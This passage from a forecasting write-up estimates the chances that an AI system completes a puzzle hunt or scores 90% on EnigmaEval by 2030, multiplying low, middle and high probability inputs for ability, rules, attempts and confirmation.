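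The rules affect the result most because their high value is 3.6 times their low value, the largest ratio of the four inputs. Someone who knew the organisers' plans could narrow that range, and the answer might then depend mainly on the weekend itself. The products in the bottom row are more extreme than a realistic range because the four inputs are unlikely to all be at their low values, or all at their high values, together.

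Splitting an event into steps can also produce too low a figure if the forecaster forgets that each step's probability depends on the earlier steps. For example, if the organisers invite a company to run an exhibition, a team is almost certain to enter, and the organisers may adapt the physical tasks for it. Dependence can also lower the probability, because organisers have more reason to ban a system that solves nearly everything. The middle inputs are meant to account for both effects, but there is no data on either.

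Even if the rules were certain to admit an AI team, the middle estimate would rise only to 29%. A trader who thinks 30% is a fair price must therefore be more optimistic about at least one other condition. The sceptic who wanted to buy NO shares until the price fell to 5–10% would be about right if the organisers were likely to ban AI, since the low input for the rules gives an estimate of 7%.

### Two easier targets

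Scoring 90% on EnigmaEval requires no cooperation from anyone who runs a hunt. Completing an online hunt requires some, but less than completing the Mystery Hunt. For this comparison, the online hunt must be new, have no physical tasks and include puzzles as hard as many in the Mystery Hunt. Both targets have the same limits on human help and the same deadline of January 2030. Each cell gives the low, middle and high inputs.

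| Condition | Online hunt | 90% on EnigmaEval |
|---|---|---|
| A system can solve enough of the puzzles | 55%, 85%, 95% | 50%, 80%, 95% |
| The rules admit it | 70%, 90%, 100% | 90%, 95%, 100% |
| Somebody makes a valid attempt | 65%, 85%, 95% | 70%, 90%, 100% |
| The attempt succeeds in time and gets confirmation | 60%, 85%, 95% | 80%, 90%, 100% |
| All four multiplied (own calculation) | 15%, 55%, 86% | 25%, 62%, 95% |

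An AI team would have many more online hunts to choose from. Irpan took part in five other hunts in 2025, all of which had puzzles that take three hours or more and would fit into the Mystery Hunt. At that rate, there would be about 15 by the end of 2029, and an AI team would need to complete only one. Most are shorter than the Mystery Hunt, so a few unsolved puzzles are less likely to keep the team from finishing, and online hunts don't require anyone to reach a classroom before it closes.

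Some online hunts, such as the Key Clues Challenge, would still exclude an AI team. Puzzle University's *University Policies* let solvers use any outside source, including people outside the hunt, but prohibit code that interacts with the hunt site. An AI agent that opened puzzles and submitted answers through a browser might break that rule. Human helpers could instead copy the puzzles and type in the answers, which Manifold's terms would allow as data entry.

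For EnigmaEval, the middle input for ability is the 80% base rate from the earlier comparison with other long-lasting tests. The rules are a minor concern because anyone can download the puzzles, although Scale Labs could refuse to list models that had trained on them. People might also stop running the benchmark before any model reaches 90%. Grading errors could keep a strong model just below that score, and a weaker model could pass it by training on the published answers.

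For both easier targets, ability affects the estimate most. Moving it from its low to its high value raises the estimate from 36% to 62% for the online hunt and from 38% to 73% for EnigmaEval. The Mystery Hunt's estimate is lower mainly because of its rules and the demands of the live event. Using the online hunt's middle values for those two conditions would raise it from 17% to 40%.
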